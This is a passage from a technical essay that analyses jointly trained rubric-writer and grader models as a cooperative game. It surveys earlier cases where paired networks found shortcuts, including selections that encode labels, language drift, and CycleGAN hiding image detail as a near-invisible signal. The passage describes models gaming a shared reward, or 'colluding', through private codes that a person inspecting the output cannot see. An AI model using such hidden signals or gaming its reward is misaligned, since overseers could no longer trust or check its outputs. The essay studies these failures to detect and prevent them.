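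The same could happen with a rubric. Six criteria that all measure sentence length would give very consistent scores and sort the explanations into two groups, with no way to tell which of the short-sentence explanations was best. The one-criterion formula can't show this, because for a fixed validity above one half, more reliability always raises $P$. The paradox appears when the search for consistency changes the criteria themselves, as it can when the writer is being trained. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied to Loevinger that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong measure for the question, and that with a suitable one the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range.

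### Two stable outcomes when the grader learns

So far the grader's skill has been fixed. In Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW the grader learns too, and it can become better at a difficult criterion. Suppose practice on the deep criterion raises its reliability from 60% to 95%, while practice on the surface criterion raises that one from 98% to 100%. A criterion that the grader hasn't practised stays where it was. The chance of a correct verdict, which is the reward for both models, is then:

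| | Grader practised the deep criterion | Grader practised the surface criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Writer uses the deep criterion** | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| **Writer uses the surface criterion** | 0.692 | 0.70 |

This is a *common-payoff game*, meaning that both players always receive the same reward. The deep pair gets 0.86, while the surface pair can't exceed 0.70 however much the grader is trained, because the surface criterion is right only 70% of the time.

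Both of these outcomes are stable. At 0.70, a writer that switches to the deep criterion drops to 0.58, because its grader can't apply it. A grader that switches to practising the deep criterion drops to 0.692, because its writer never includes that criterion. Game theorists call an outcome where no player gains by changing alone a *Nash equilibrium*. The pair would do much better at 0.86, but both models would have to change to get there.

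This outcome may be more stable in training than the table suggests, even though the grader gains less than one percentage point by staying at 0.70. The grader learns only from the rubrics the writer produces, so a writer that has settled on sentence length gives it no practice on anything else.

The order in which the writer and grader are trained can decide which outcome they reach. Suppose the writer starts with an even mix of the two criteria, the grader improves on each criterion in proportion to how much of its practice uses that criterion, and each phase runs until the model being trained has found its best response.

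If the writer goes first, it moves entirely to the surface criterion, because 0.692 is higher than 0.58. The grader then trains only on that criterion, and the pair stops at 0.70.

If the grader goes first, half of its practice is on the deep criterion, and its reliability there rises to 77.5%. The deep criterion now scores 0.72 and the surface one 0.696, so the writer switches to the deep one. In the next round the grader practises only on the deep criterion, and the pair reaches 0.86. The models, the data and the reward are the same in both runs.

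With these numbers, training the grader first works only if at least about 42% of the writer's rubrics are deep after the warm-up. With a smaller share, the grader doesn't get enough practice for the deep criterion to earn more reward than the easy one, and the pair still ends at 0.70. Xu and colleagues found lower accuracy when they updated the writer first, which fits this account, but inconsistent grading would explain much of that result equally well.

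### What is already known about teams

Economists and control theorists have long studied this problem. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) describes a team as an organization whose members have different information and control different decisions but share one payoff. Ho and Chu credit the economist Jacob Marschak with first formulating the problem. They call a set of decision rules "member-by-member optimal" if no member can improve the payoff by changing only their own rule, and they note that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for the team's best result.

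A team's best joint strategy is always an equilibrium, because if one member could improve on it alone, it wouldn't be the best. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) attributes this point to Marschak and the economist Roy Radner. But a team can also get stuck in an equilibrium that isn't the best. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, proves that an equilibrium in a common-payoff game can fall short of the best outcome by any amount.

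The same monograph explains why alternating training doesn't prevent this. While one player is frozen, the other faces a single-player problem, which standard methods can solve, but the solution depends on the frozen partner's strategy. In the stag hunt, a classic two-player game, a hunter gets 4 for hunting a stag with a partner, 1 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting a hare. The best choice is therefore to hunt whatever the frozen partner hunts. Each phase of training can find that best choice and still leave both players hunting hares, which is the worse equilibrium.

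Improving one member at a time is enough under certain conditions. Yüksel and Saldi (2017), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions*, describe the main one, convexity of the team's expected cost. For a reward, the equivalent condition means roughly that the reward never falls on the way from one strategy to a better one. The criteria game does not meet this condition, because if both models shift gradually and in step from the surface criterion to the deep one, the chance of a correct verdict falls from 0.70 to about 0.686 before it rises.

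Writers and graders are also difficult to optimise as a team because the team is *dynamic*, which Yüksel and Saldi define as one member's action affecting what another observes. Here, the writer's rubric is part of what the grader reads. Ho and Chu found that in dynamic teams convexity can fail even when the cost function is a simple quadratic in the decisions. *Regularized Stochastic Team Problems* (Saldi, 2020) describes a "person-by-person approach" that looks for a Nash equilibrium, and alternating training resembles it. That approach can find the team's optimum when there is only one equilibrium, but the criteria game has two.

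Learners can also miss the best outcome because their partner is unpredictable. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a game with three actions in which the players earn 3 if both choose A and lose 6 if only one does. Choosing A is worthwhile only if the partner chooses it at least two fifths of the time. A partner exploring at random does so one third of the time, so both players learn to avoid the best action. In a similar game in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, two independent learners end up with a reward of 4 when 10 was available.

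The criteria game differs from these because, against a grader equally likely to have practised either criterion, the deep criterion has the higher expected reward, at 0.72 compared with 0.696 for sentence length. The grader's initial weakness at the deep criterion, rather than uncertainty about the grader, therefore pushes the writer towards sentence length. A developer can address that weakness before the writer begins to adapt.

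### How much depends on the assumptions

The game's assumptions are that one criterion decides the verdict, that labels are correct, that the grader's mistakes are equally likely whichever answer is better, and, most importantly, that each mistake reverses the verdict.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence about how graders err. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not being trained, check constructed answers to science questions against ten-point checklists. Zhu knew which points each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the model misjudged 4.72% of the points, and almost all the mistakes were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

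Imagine a pair in which one answer contains a point and the other doesn't. A lenient grader's usual mistake is to pass both, which gives a tie and not a reversal. If a coin flip settles ties and $c$ is the share of pairs that the grader separates correctly, then

$$P = cv + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c)$$

With $c=0.6$, the deep criterion now earns 0.74, while the surface criterion, with $c=0.98$, earns 0.696. The reward therefore favours the deep criterion from the start, and would favour the surface one only if the grader failed to separate the answers on more than about half of the pairs. The reward can favour easy criteria under both assumptions, but a grader whose mistakes are mostly ties has to be much worse before this happens. Rubric-ARM's grader has to name a winner and Rubric-ARROW's uses probability margins to avoid ties, so neither fits the lenient model exactly.

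Allowing several criteria doesn't necessarily help the deep ones. If mistakes reverse verdicts and are independent, a majority vote between the surface criterion and two deep criteria is correct 67.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the surface criterion alone. Three independent surface criteria would reach 77.4%, though criteria about sentence length, word length and paragraph length would overlap too much to achieve this.

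### The case for easy criteria

If a grader can't apply a criterion ($q=0.5$), its verdicts are coin flips even when the criterion is perfectly valid, and a policy trained on them would learn nothing. In the example, the writer raises the share of correct verdicts from 58% to 69.2% by choosing the surface criterion. If the labels are right, this is a real improvement and a sensible use of a weak grader. The pair has missed a better outcome, but this isn't collusion by the definition used here, since the reward rose because the verdicts tracked quality more closely.

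*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues for a similar priority in evaluating graders. It first tests whether a grader gives consistent results when the wording of its prompt changes, and compares the grader with humans only if it passes. This order makes sense because disagreement with humans is hard to interpret when the grader's own results are inconsistent.

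Correct labels also limit how much reliability can raise the reward. For any criterion with a validity of at least one half, $P$ can't exceed $v$. A rule unrelated to quality earns 0.5 even with a perfect grader. Once a criterion is reliable, the incentives reverse, and improving validity raises the reward more than improving reliability. For the surface criterion at $q=0.98$, one more point of validity adds 0.96 points to $P$, while one more point of reliability adds 0.4. As graders improve, the reward comes closer to ranking criteria by validity alone. On this view, a pair favours easy criteria only temporarily, while its grader is weak.

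A criterion can also be both easy to check and deep. "A ten-year-old could follow this" could become "explains that air scatters blue light more than red, without using the word *wavelength*", which is easier to check and may be just as valid. Li and colleagues' trained writer does something like this when it puts expected answers into its criteria. Zhu's results suggest that small changes could help a lot, since five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes. A writer that reworded those five lines would make grading more reliable without losing anything the checklist measures.

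Li and colleagues also tested EvoLM's rubrics outside its training tasks. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by experts, GPT-4.1 ranked answers using the experts' rubrics, and the frozen 1.7-billion-parameter grader ranked the same answers using generated rubrics. The grader agreed with the ranking based on the experts' rubrics on 58.4% of pairs when it used EvoLM's rubrics and 52.5% when it used rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote on request. On ResearchQA, a similar test with research questions, the figures were 59.3% and 51.0%.

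This counts against the idea that the writer had merely learned tricks for its training data. But it doesn't show that the criteria were more valid, because the writer had trained with the same grader. If both sets of HealthBench rubrics had a validity of 70%, a rise in reliability from about 56% to 71% would produce the whole difference.

Zhu raises a more general problem with putting reliability first. Many reliability statistics depend on the answers as well as the grader. One common statistic, KR-20, was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the grader's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. A consistency score can therefore make a criterion look easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the grader's skill. Measuring how often a grader applies a criterion correctly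 requires answers whose correct verdicts are already known.

### When labels no longer correct the pair

The defence of easy criteria relies on the labels to penalize invalid ones. Suppose that the people who labelled the explanations were in a hurry and tended to pick whichever was quicker to read. Short sentences now match the label 70% of the time but match real quality only 55% of the time. The deep criterion matches the label 80% of the time and real quality 90%. With an unpractised grader:

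| Criterion | Verdict matches the label | Verdict matches real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Surface | 0.692 | 0.548 |

Training still selects the surface criterion, but this time the verdicts get worse as the reward goes up, which is collusion in the sense used here. Training the grader first might still lead the pair to the deep criterion, since a practised grader would match the label 77% of the time with that criterion and at most 70% with the surface one. If the labellers' habit were stronger and short sentences matched the label 80% of the time, the surface criterion would give the pair the highest reward. No update schedule could fix that, because the pair would already be maximising its agreement with the labels.

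It is not known whether the labels behind Rubric-ARM have this kind of bias, but one of Xu and colleagues' results shows how much a surface feature can matter. They tested their GRPO-trained policy on AlpacaEval, where a model compares the policy's answers with those of a reference model. The policy's win rate rose by 22.7 points, from 33.5% to 56.2%. On the version that corrects for answer length, it rose by only 8.6 points, from 36.2% to 44.8%. A policy trained with RM-R1, a single-model judge, showed the same pattern, gaining 19.7 points before the correction and 6.5 after, so joint training is probably not the cause. Some of the difference may also come from the benchmark's own judge, which could rate longer answers higher regardless of what the policy learned.

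Labels that the models produce themselves are an even weaker check. EvoLM treats the policy's newer answer as better than an older one, so any habit that grows during training will distinguish the two. If the rubrics reward short sentences, the policy writes more of them, and short sentences then look like a sign of quality in the next set of pairs.

EvoLM's second way of building preference pairs is even more circular. The policy answers a question once with a rubric in view and once without, and the answer written with the rubric is labelled as better. If the rubric required a title in capital letters, the answer labelled as better would have one, and the rubric writer would earn its reward by continuing to include that criterion.

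The third method has a firmer basis. The policy reads an answer, guesses what question prompted it, and answers the guessed question. The method treats the original answer as better. Since the guess is often slightly off, this rewards criteria that check whether an answer addresses what the user asked.

EvoLM's final policy improved on tests that its own labels couldn't influence. It scored 86.2% on the programming benchmark HumanEval+, compared with 73.7% for a policy trained with the same frozen grader on rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B. Unit tests decide that score, so the self-made labels must have carried real information about quality. On AlpacaEval, the one open-ended test in the set, EvoLM's policy scored lower, 42.2% compared with 45.9%. A gap of under four points on one benchmark may be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if concrete criteria help most where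 answers are easy to check.

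## Shortcuts found when cooperating networks are trained together

The criteria game in the last section used invented numbers, but real pairs of networks have settled on inferior outcomes in much the same way. In the older systems described here, one network sends a message to another, and both earn the same reward when the second gets the answer right. Both networks were learning unless stated otherwise. They didn't write rubrics, and most were small and started with no knowledge of language, but they are still useful evidence because the experimenters could often compare the messages with words that people had marked or with a reference translation.

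### Choosing words that explain a prediction

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A *selector* marks a few words in a review. A *predictor* sees only those words and estimates the rating that the reviewer gave to one aspect of the beer, such as its appearance. The marked words are a *rationale*, meaning that they are supposed to explain the prediction. Both networks minimize the same cost:

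$$\text{cost}=(\text{predicted rating}-\text{true rating})^2+\lambda_1 n+\lambda_2 b$$

Here $n$ is the number of words selected and $b$ is the number of switches between selected and unselected words, so the last two terms favour short, unbroken phrases. The selector is trained without labels for the correct words, just as Rubric-ARM's writer is trained without labels for the correct criteria.

For appearance, 96.3% of the words this pair selected came from sentences that annotators had linked to appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that weighted words by attention. A shared reward therefore doesn't always lead to a shortcut. The type of label may have helped, though. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that fine-grained ratings give the selector more feedback than two-class labels, which makes private codes less likely. The preference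 labels in rubric training are two-class labels.

### A selection that encodes the label

Suppose each restaurant review is labeled as positive or not, and the selector may mark only one word. The predictor receives that word and its position, with every other word blanked out.

| Review | Label | Informative choice | Encoding choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup tasted wonderful tonight | Positive | wonderful | The |
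| The waiter forgot our order | Negative | forgot | order |
| We will happily come back | Positive | happily | We |
| The bread was not fresh | Negative | not, or fresh | fresh |

In the last column, the selector marks the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. Once the predictor has learned this rule, it gets all four labels right without using the meaning of any word. The informative choices do worse, because "fresh" alone suggests the wrong label for the fourth review and "not" alone could come from "not bad".

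The shared reward is therefore higher for the code. If the selector can correctly classify 90% of reviews by reading them in full, and the best single word is enough to classify 75%, using the code gives a reward of 0.90 and choosing the most informative word gives 0.75. A reader who had never trained with this selector would see "The", "order", "We" and "fresh", and could do little better than guess.

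A message *informs* if any competent reader could use its content to work out the answer. It *encodes the verdict* if the sender has already worked out the answer and the message only signals which one it is.

Yu, Chang and colleagues call this failure *degeneration* and describe a similar code based on first and last words. They also found what may be a real case. When they trained a selector and predictor to judge beers' appearance from reviews, the selector tended to mark colour words. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". The pair was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full reviews. But colour may also be real evidence of how a beer looks.

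Their clearer evidence came from adding a classifier that read the whole review and passed its predicted label to the selector. With about 10% of the words selected, the pair's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86% to 68%. The selector was also leaving out most of the evidence. On a second set of reviews, a separate network could predict the label 85.8% of the time from the words that this selector had left out, almost as well as from the full text (87.1%).

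Yu, Chang and colleagues then penalized the selector when a third network could predict the label too well from the leftover words. On the first set of reviews, the match with human annotations returned to 86%, and accuracy stayed at 86%.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more extreme case in images. An existing method called L2X selected a single pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit, and its predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit's shape, but the choice of pixel can encode the digit, since there are 784 pixels to choose from and only ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the reward penalizes each selected feature, then the best strategy for the selector and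 predictor never selects more than one feature.

To expose the code, they trained a separate evaluator on random selections of pixels, so it couldn't learn L2X's code. Given the pixels L2X chose, it classified 11.4% of the digits correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The evaluator was trained on selections averaging half the image, so its accuracy may understate how much a single pixel reveals, but this can't plausibly explain an 85-point gap.

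Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, uses a predictor that also learns only from random selections. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. Two radiologists later ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57.

Training a new predictor on L2X's selections would not have exposed the problem, because the new predictor could have learned the same code. An outside reader is a useful check only if it hasn't been trained on the sender's messages.

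### Interlocking

A pair can also get stuck without a code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, consider a text with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector happens to start with sentence 2, the predictor learns to use only sentence 2. It then makes large errors whenever the selector tries sentence 1, so the selector earns more by staying with sentence 2. They call this *interlocking* and illustrate it with these rewards, which both networks share:

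| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector chooses sentence 1** | −1 | −10 |
| **Selector chooses sentence 2** | −20 | −2 |

As in the criteria game, neither network can leave the inferior outcome (−2) alone without making things worse.

They also prove a theorem about why this happens. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector chooses sentence 1, and let $\mathcal{L}^*(\pi)$ be the pair's loss once the predictor has fully adapted to that choice:

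$$\mathcal{L}^*(\pi)=\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\theta)$$

For any fixed predictor $\theta$, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses on the two sentences, so it is linear in $\pi$. The lowest loss that any predictor can reach at each $\pi$ is the minimum of these lines, which is a concave curve that can be high in the middle and low at both ends. When it is, a pair at the worse end has to increase its loss to reach the better end. The same argument applies to a writer and a grader, because the writer's expected reward is also an average over the rubrics it might produce.

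The trap requires a predictor that gets worse at one sentence as it specializes in the other. Concavity alone doesn't guarantee a trap, since a straight line is also concave. If the predictor handled both sentences equally well at every mixture, the selector could move to the better one without getting stuck.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a misleading clue to beer reviews. The first sentence of a review usually describes appearance, but the networks had to predict the rating for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They put a comma or a full stop at the start of the first sentence, choosing the mark so that it matched the palate rating 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. At all three rates, the sentences about palate were a better guide to the rating than the mark was.

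Lei and colleagues' method selected the first sentence in 24.3% of test reviews with the 70% clue and in all of them with the 80% clue. The pair's accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 82.0%, but the overlap between the selected words and those that people had marked fell from 47.3 to 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Anyone monitoring only the accuracy would have missed that the explanations had become worthless.

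The failures were much milder without planted clues. Yu, Zhang and colleagues' method, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole text with some words weighted more heavily. On ordinary reviews, it improved the overlap score for palate from 51.0 to 58.0 and for aroma from 65.9 to 70.0, but made almost no difference for appearance (72.8 and 72.9). A2R also failed in one of the planted tests. After the experimenters trained its predictor on first sentences alone for 20 passes through the data, the selector chose the first sentence in 97% of palate reviews.

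Interlocking has remained a problem since then. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from it. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that the earlier remedies only reduce it. They train the selector and the predictor separately, and use a genetic algorithm to search the whole range of possible solutions for good ones.

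### Correlations that the selector creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the selector can create a misleading correlation by itself, even when the data has no flaw such as planted punctuation.

Suppose that half of the reviews are positive and that every review contains a full stop. Full stops then reveal nothing about the label. But suppose an untrained selector happens to pick the full stop from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. Among the selections that the predictor sees,

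$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{full stop selected})=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4}=0.6$$

The predictor learns that a full stop is weak evidence of a positive review. The selector then gets a higher reward by picking full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones, which strengthens the correlation. A code can therefore develop from a chance imbalance, even if the original data has no flaw.

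In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. Another predictor, trained on full reviews, scored about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence of sentiment. The experiment gives only limited support for their explanation, because the first predictor did much worse on new reviews and could have simply memorized the training fragments.

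Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a third network to pick words from a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label. This attack often succeeded against the standard method. They then trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, which lowered the attack's success rate to around 50%. On hotel reviews about service, this extra training raised the overlap with human-marked words from 33.5 to 47.1. Accuracy changed only from 97.5% to 97.0%, so, as with the planted punctuation, it was a poor guide to whether the selections made sense.

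### Information and co-adaptation in signalling games

In a *signalling game*, the speaker network makes up its own messages, whereas a selector can only reuse words already in the text. The speaker sees an object and sends a string of symbols, a listener network tries to identify the object from the string, and both receive the same reward.

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, show that the loss in such a game splits into two parts. Let $X$ be the object and $M$ the message. Let $\rho^*$ be the ideal listener, which makes the best possible guess given how the speaker uses each message, and let $\rho$ be the actual listener. Then

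$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

The information part measures how much uncertainty about the object remains after an ideal listener has read the message. The co-adaptation part measures how far the actual listener is from the ideal one. If a message could refer to either of two equally likely objects, the information part is 1 bit. The co-adaptation part is 0 if the listener gives each object a probability of 0.5, but 0.74 bits if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, which brings the total to 1.74 bits.

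The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation part of the loss. The speaker can reduce the total loss either by making its messages less ambiguous or by choosing messages that suit how the listener currently interprets them. Rita and colleagues use "co-adaptation" for the listener's distance from the ideal, so a low co-adaptation loss means a well-matched pair.

The objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million combinations, and the networks trained on only 4,000 of them. The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training objects and new ones, so the messages were unambiguous. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones, so the way the two networks had learned to communicate about the 4,000 objects didn't generalize to the rest.

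Rita and colleagues then restarted the listener after every update to the speaker and stopped its training before it began to overfit. To score the resulting language, they trained a fresh listener on the speaker's messages and measured how accurately it identified the attributes of new objects. The score was 0.95, compared with 0.58 under ordinary continuous training. Because both scores came from fresh listeners, the difference must have come from the speaker's messages, which were worse when the speaker had trained with an overfitted listener.

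The effect was smaller with photographs and depended on the amount of data. Early stopping raised the score from 0.39 to 0.69 with 1% of a set of celebrity faces, but only from 0.94 to 0.97 with the full set.

When Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation part from the speaker's loss, generalization fell by 15 points. Training with a listener that was still learning pushed the speaker towards a more regular language. The harm came from adapting to a listener that had overfitted the training examples.

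### Language drift

A pair of networks that starts with a human language can also move away from it. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two networks that had already learned to translate, one from French to English and one from English to German. They then trained the two together, rewarding the first when its English helped the second produce the right German. They measured each translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation.

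| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both networks learn | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When both networks learned freely, the German improved by 8.2 points while the English lost more than half its score. Training only the second network would have produced 6.1 of those points without damaging the English. The Rubric-ARM experiments don't include an equivalent comparison.

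Rewarding fluent English reduced the drift, but fluency doesn't guarantee the right meaning. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a pair that uses "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. The picture reward addresses this because the English sentence must also help a separate model identify the image that the French sentence describes. The two constraints together gave better English and better German than unconstrained training, so the drift had led the pair to an inferior solution and wasn't needed for a higher reward.

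Drift is harder to notice when the words themselves look unchanged. In a simple game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), the receiver correctly identified some objects from messages that were wrong under the original vocabulary. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied a case closer to rubrics, in which a speaker had to describe one of two pictures so that a listener could tell which was meant. In one version, a frozen captioning model proposed 20 captions, and the speaker learned only to choose among them.

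Even a speaker that can only choose ready-made captions could develop a private convention with its listener. For instance, "Jenny is sitting" might be true of both pictures, but the listener could have learned to associate it with the one that contains a campfire. A person reading the same caption could not tell which picture was meant. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of this research, calls this difference in interpretation *pragmatic drift* and attributes it to the speaker and listener adapting to each other. Lazaridou and colleagues expected less drift with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions.

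### The hidden signal in CycleGAN

CycleGAN converts images from one type to another, such as aerial photographs to maps. One network converts the image and another converts it back, and training rewards the pair when the result matches the original. A map omits most of a photograph's detail, so an exact reconstruction should be impossible. Chu and colleagues (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the first network hid the missing detail in the map as a signal almost too faint to see, and the second network used it to rebuild the photograph. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) credits them as the first to describe CycleGAN as a way of encoding hidden information. The converted image looked like an ordinary map, so inspecting it would not have revealed how the two networks were obtaining the reward.

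### What carries over to writers and graders

Each of these failures has a possible counterpart in rubric training:

| Older case | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|
| The selection encodes the label | The wording or order of the criteria signals which answer won |
| Interlocking | The grader becomes skilled only at criteria the writer already uses |
| The selector creates a correlation | A writer that sees the answers includes an irrelevant criterion mainly when it favours the winner |
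| The listener overfits | A grader that has memorized its training pairs gives the writer poor feedback |
| Language drift | A criterion such as "vivid language" becomes a cue for length |
| CycleGAN's hidden signal | Small details of phrasing affect the grader but mean nothing to a person |

The first and third counterparts require a writer that has information about the winning answer. A selector can encode the label because it sees the whole text and can classify it. The writers in Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW see only the prompt $x$. If the two answers come in random order, the rubric $r$ gives no information about which position holds the winner $o^\star$:

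$$P(o^\star=A\mid x,r)=P(o^\star=A\mid x)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A writer that sees only the prompt cannot pass on a verdict about a particular pair of answers, even in code, because it hasn't seen them. The exception would be a prompt that appeared several times during training with the same two answers, since the writer could gradually learn what the winner looked like. The writer can still pass on a general rule, such as "prefer the longer answer".

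In C2, where the writer sees both answers but the two models don't adapt to each other, a private code is unlikely. The writer could still favour its chosen winner with a criterion about a detail that only that answer contains, such as a particular date. An outside grader could apply that criterion correctly and reach the same verdict, so replacing the grader would not expose the problem. Later systems can avoid this problem by hiding the answers from the writer.

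The overfitting counterpart can occur whatever the writer sees. If Rubric-ARM's writer trains on pairs that the grader has just trained on, the grader may have memorized some of the labels. It would then judge those pairs correctly under almost any rubric, so the writer's reward would be a poor measure of its criteria. Xu and colleagues don't report a test for this.

Interlocking is probably weaker in rubric training than in the beer-review experiments. The beer-review predictors started with almost no ability to read, so they couldn't use a sentence the selector never chose. A grader built on Qwen3-8B can already apply many criteria its writer has never produced, though perhaps not reliably.

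Rubrics are also readable text, so a person would notice if the writer started producing gibberish. GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model also makes this unlikely, much as the fluency reward did for Lee and colleagues. But neither readability nor the penalty ensures that the grader interprets a fluent criterion correctly. When Rubric-ARROW's grader treated "directly address" as "answer correctly" in the birdwatching example, the criterion still looked ordinary. If joint training had caused that reading, nobody could have discovered it from the rubric alone.

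## How rubrics change during training

Five studies from 2026 tracked a writer's rubrics during reinforcement learning or compared them before and after. All five kept the grader frozen. In four, the writer and the policy were the same model, and in the fifth, ReVeR, only the writer was trained. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW also train the grader, but their papers don't report comparable statistics.

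### From short labels to specific checks

Li and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B as both EvoLM's rubric writer and its policy, alternating between the two roles every 50 updates. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B gave each answer a single score between 0 and 1 based on the whole rubric. In the main run, all preference pairs treated the policy's current answer as better than one from 20 to 100 policy updates earlier.

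They then compared the rubrics for 100 fixed prompts. In the table, a "label" is any criterion of 40 characters or fewer, and the last four rows are percentages.

| Measure | Untrained Qwen3-8B | EvoLM, step 100 | EvoLM, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Characters per criterion | 57 | 59 | 112 |
| Criteria with a specific value | 6.9 | 6.9 | 19.3 |
| Criteria that check a constraint | 7.7 | 7.5 | 20.3 |
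| Labels | 21.9 | 23.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight on the heaviest criterion | 33.6 | 59.1 | 64.7 |

One prompt asks for a three-paragraph summary that uses the word "innovation" at least twice per paragraph and avoids "obsolete" and "manual". The untrained model's criteria include "Keyword Frequency" and "Exclusion of Forbidden Words", which leave the grader to work out which words and how many. The trained writer names the words and the count. The requirement is the same, but a small grader has less to infer, so grading becomes more reliable without becoming less valid.

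The counts behind the table are crude because Li and colleagues sorted the criteria with text-matching rules. "Provides the correct maximum area (144)" has 39 characters, so it counts as a label even though it states the exact answer. The rules also count a number copied from the prompt, such as "three paragraphs", as a specific value, just like one the writer worked out itself. The number of criteria with a specific value roughly doubled between steps 100 and 1,000, from about 26 to 58, but their share nearly tripled because the rubrics got shorter.

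How the rubrics changed also depended on the writer's instructions. When the prompt asked for 5 to 10 criteria, the rubrics grew from 4.9 criteria to 11.4 instead of shrinking. Labels still fell from 13.0% to 5.2%, and constraint checks rose from 9.8% to 17.2%. Specific values barely changed, from 5.1% to 7.3%.

Some of the extra detail may make grading harder. The main prompt required each criterion to cover only one aspect, but one of the trained writer's criteria for the summary covers the number of paragraphs, their titles and the separators between them. Combining several checks in one sentence could bring back the grading errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found with two-part criteria.

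In two of Li and colleagues' examples, the rubric also loses something the user asked for. One prompt requests a 500-word article with three titled sections. At step 100, the rubric gave 10% of its weight to the word count. At step 1,000, its three criteria were all about the sections and their contents, and none mentioned length. A 1.7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to count 500 words accurately, so a criterion about length would have added little to the writer's reward. In the other example, a user describes a constant sense of dread and asks for help understanding it. The early rubric gave its largest weight, 40%, to explaining what dread is. The final rubric gave 60% to addressing the feeling and offering coping strategies, such as grounding techniques and professional help. These strategies are easier to spot in an answer than a good explanation, but the user hadn't asked for them.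 Li and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate increasing detail and did not measure how often requirements disappeared.

### When the rubric contains the answer

For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, EvoLM's final rubric puts 80% of the weight on "the correct maximum area of 144, derived from the given perimeter of 48". The grader no longer has to follow the solution and can look for 144 instead.

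The reward gives the writer a reason to concentrate weight in this way. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the grader gives the two answers $s_k^+$ and $s_k^-$ on it, the gap between their total scores is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(s_k^+-s_k^-),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

If two solutions differ only in their final number, a rubric with five equal weights produces a score gap of 0.20, and one with 80% of its weight on the final number produces a gap of 0.80.

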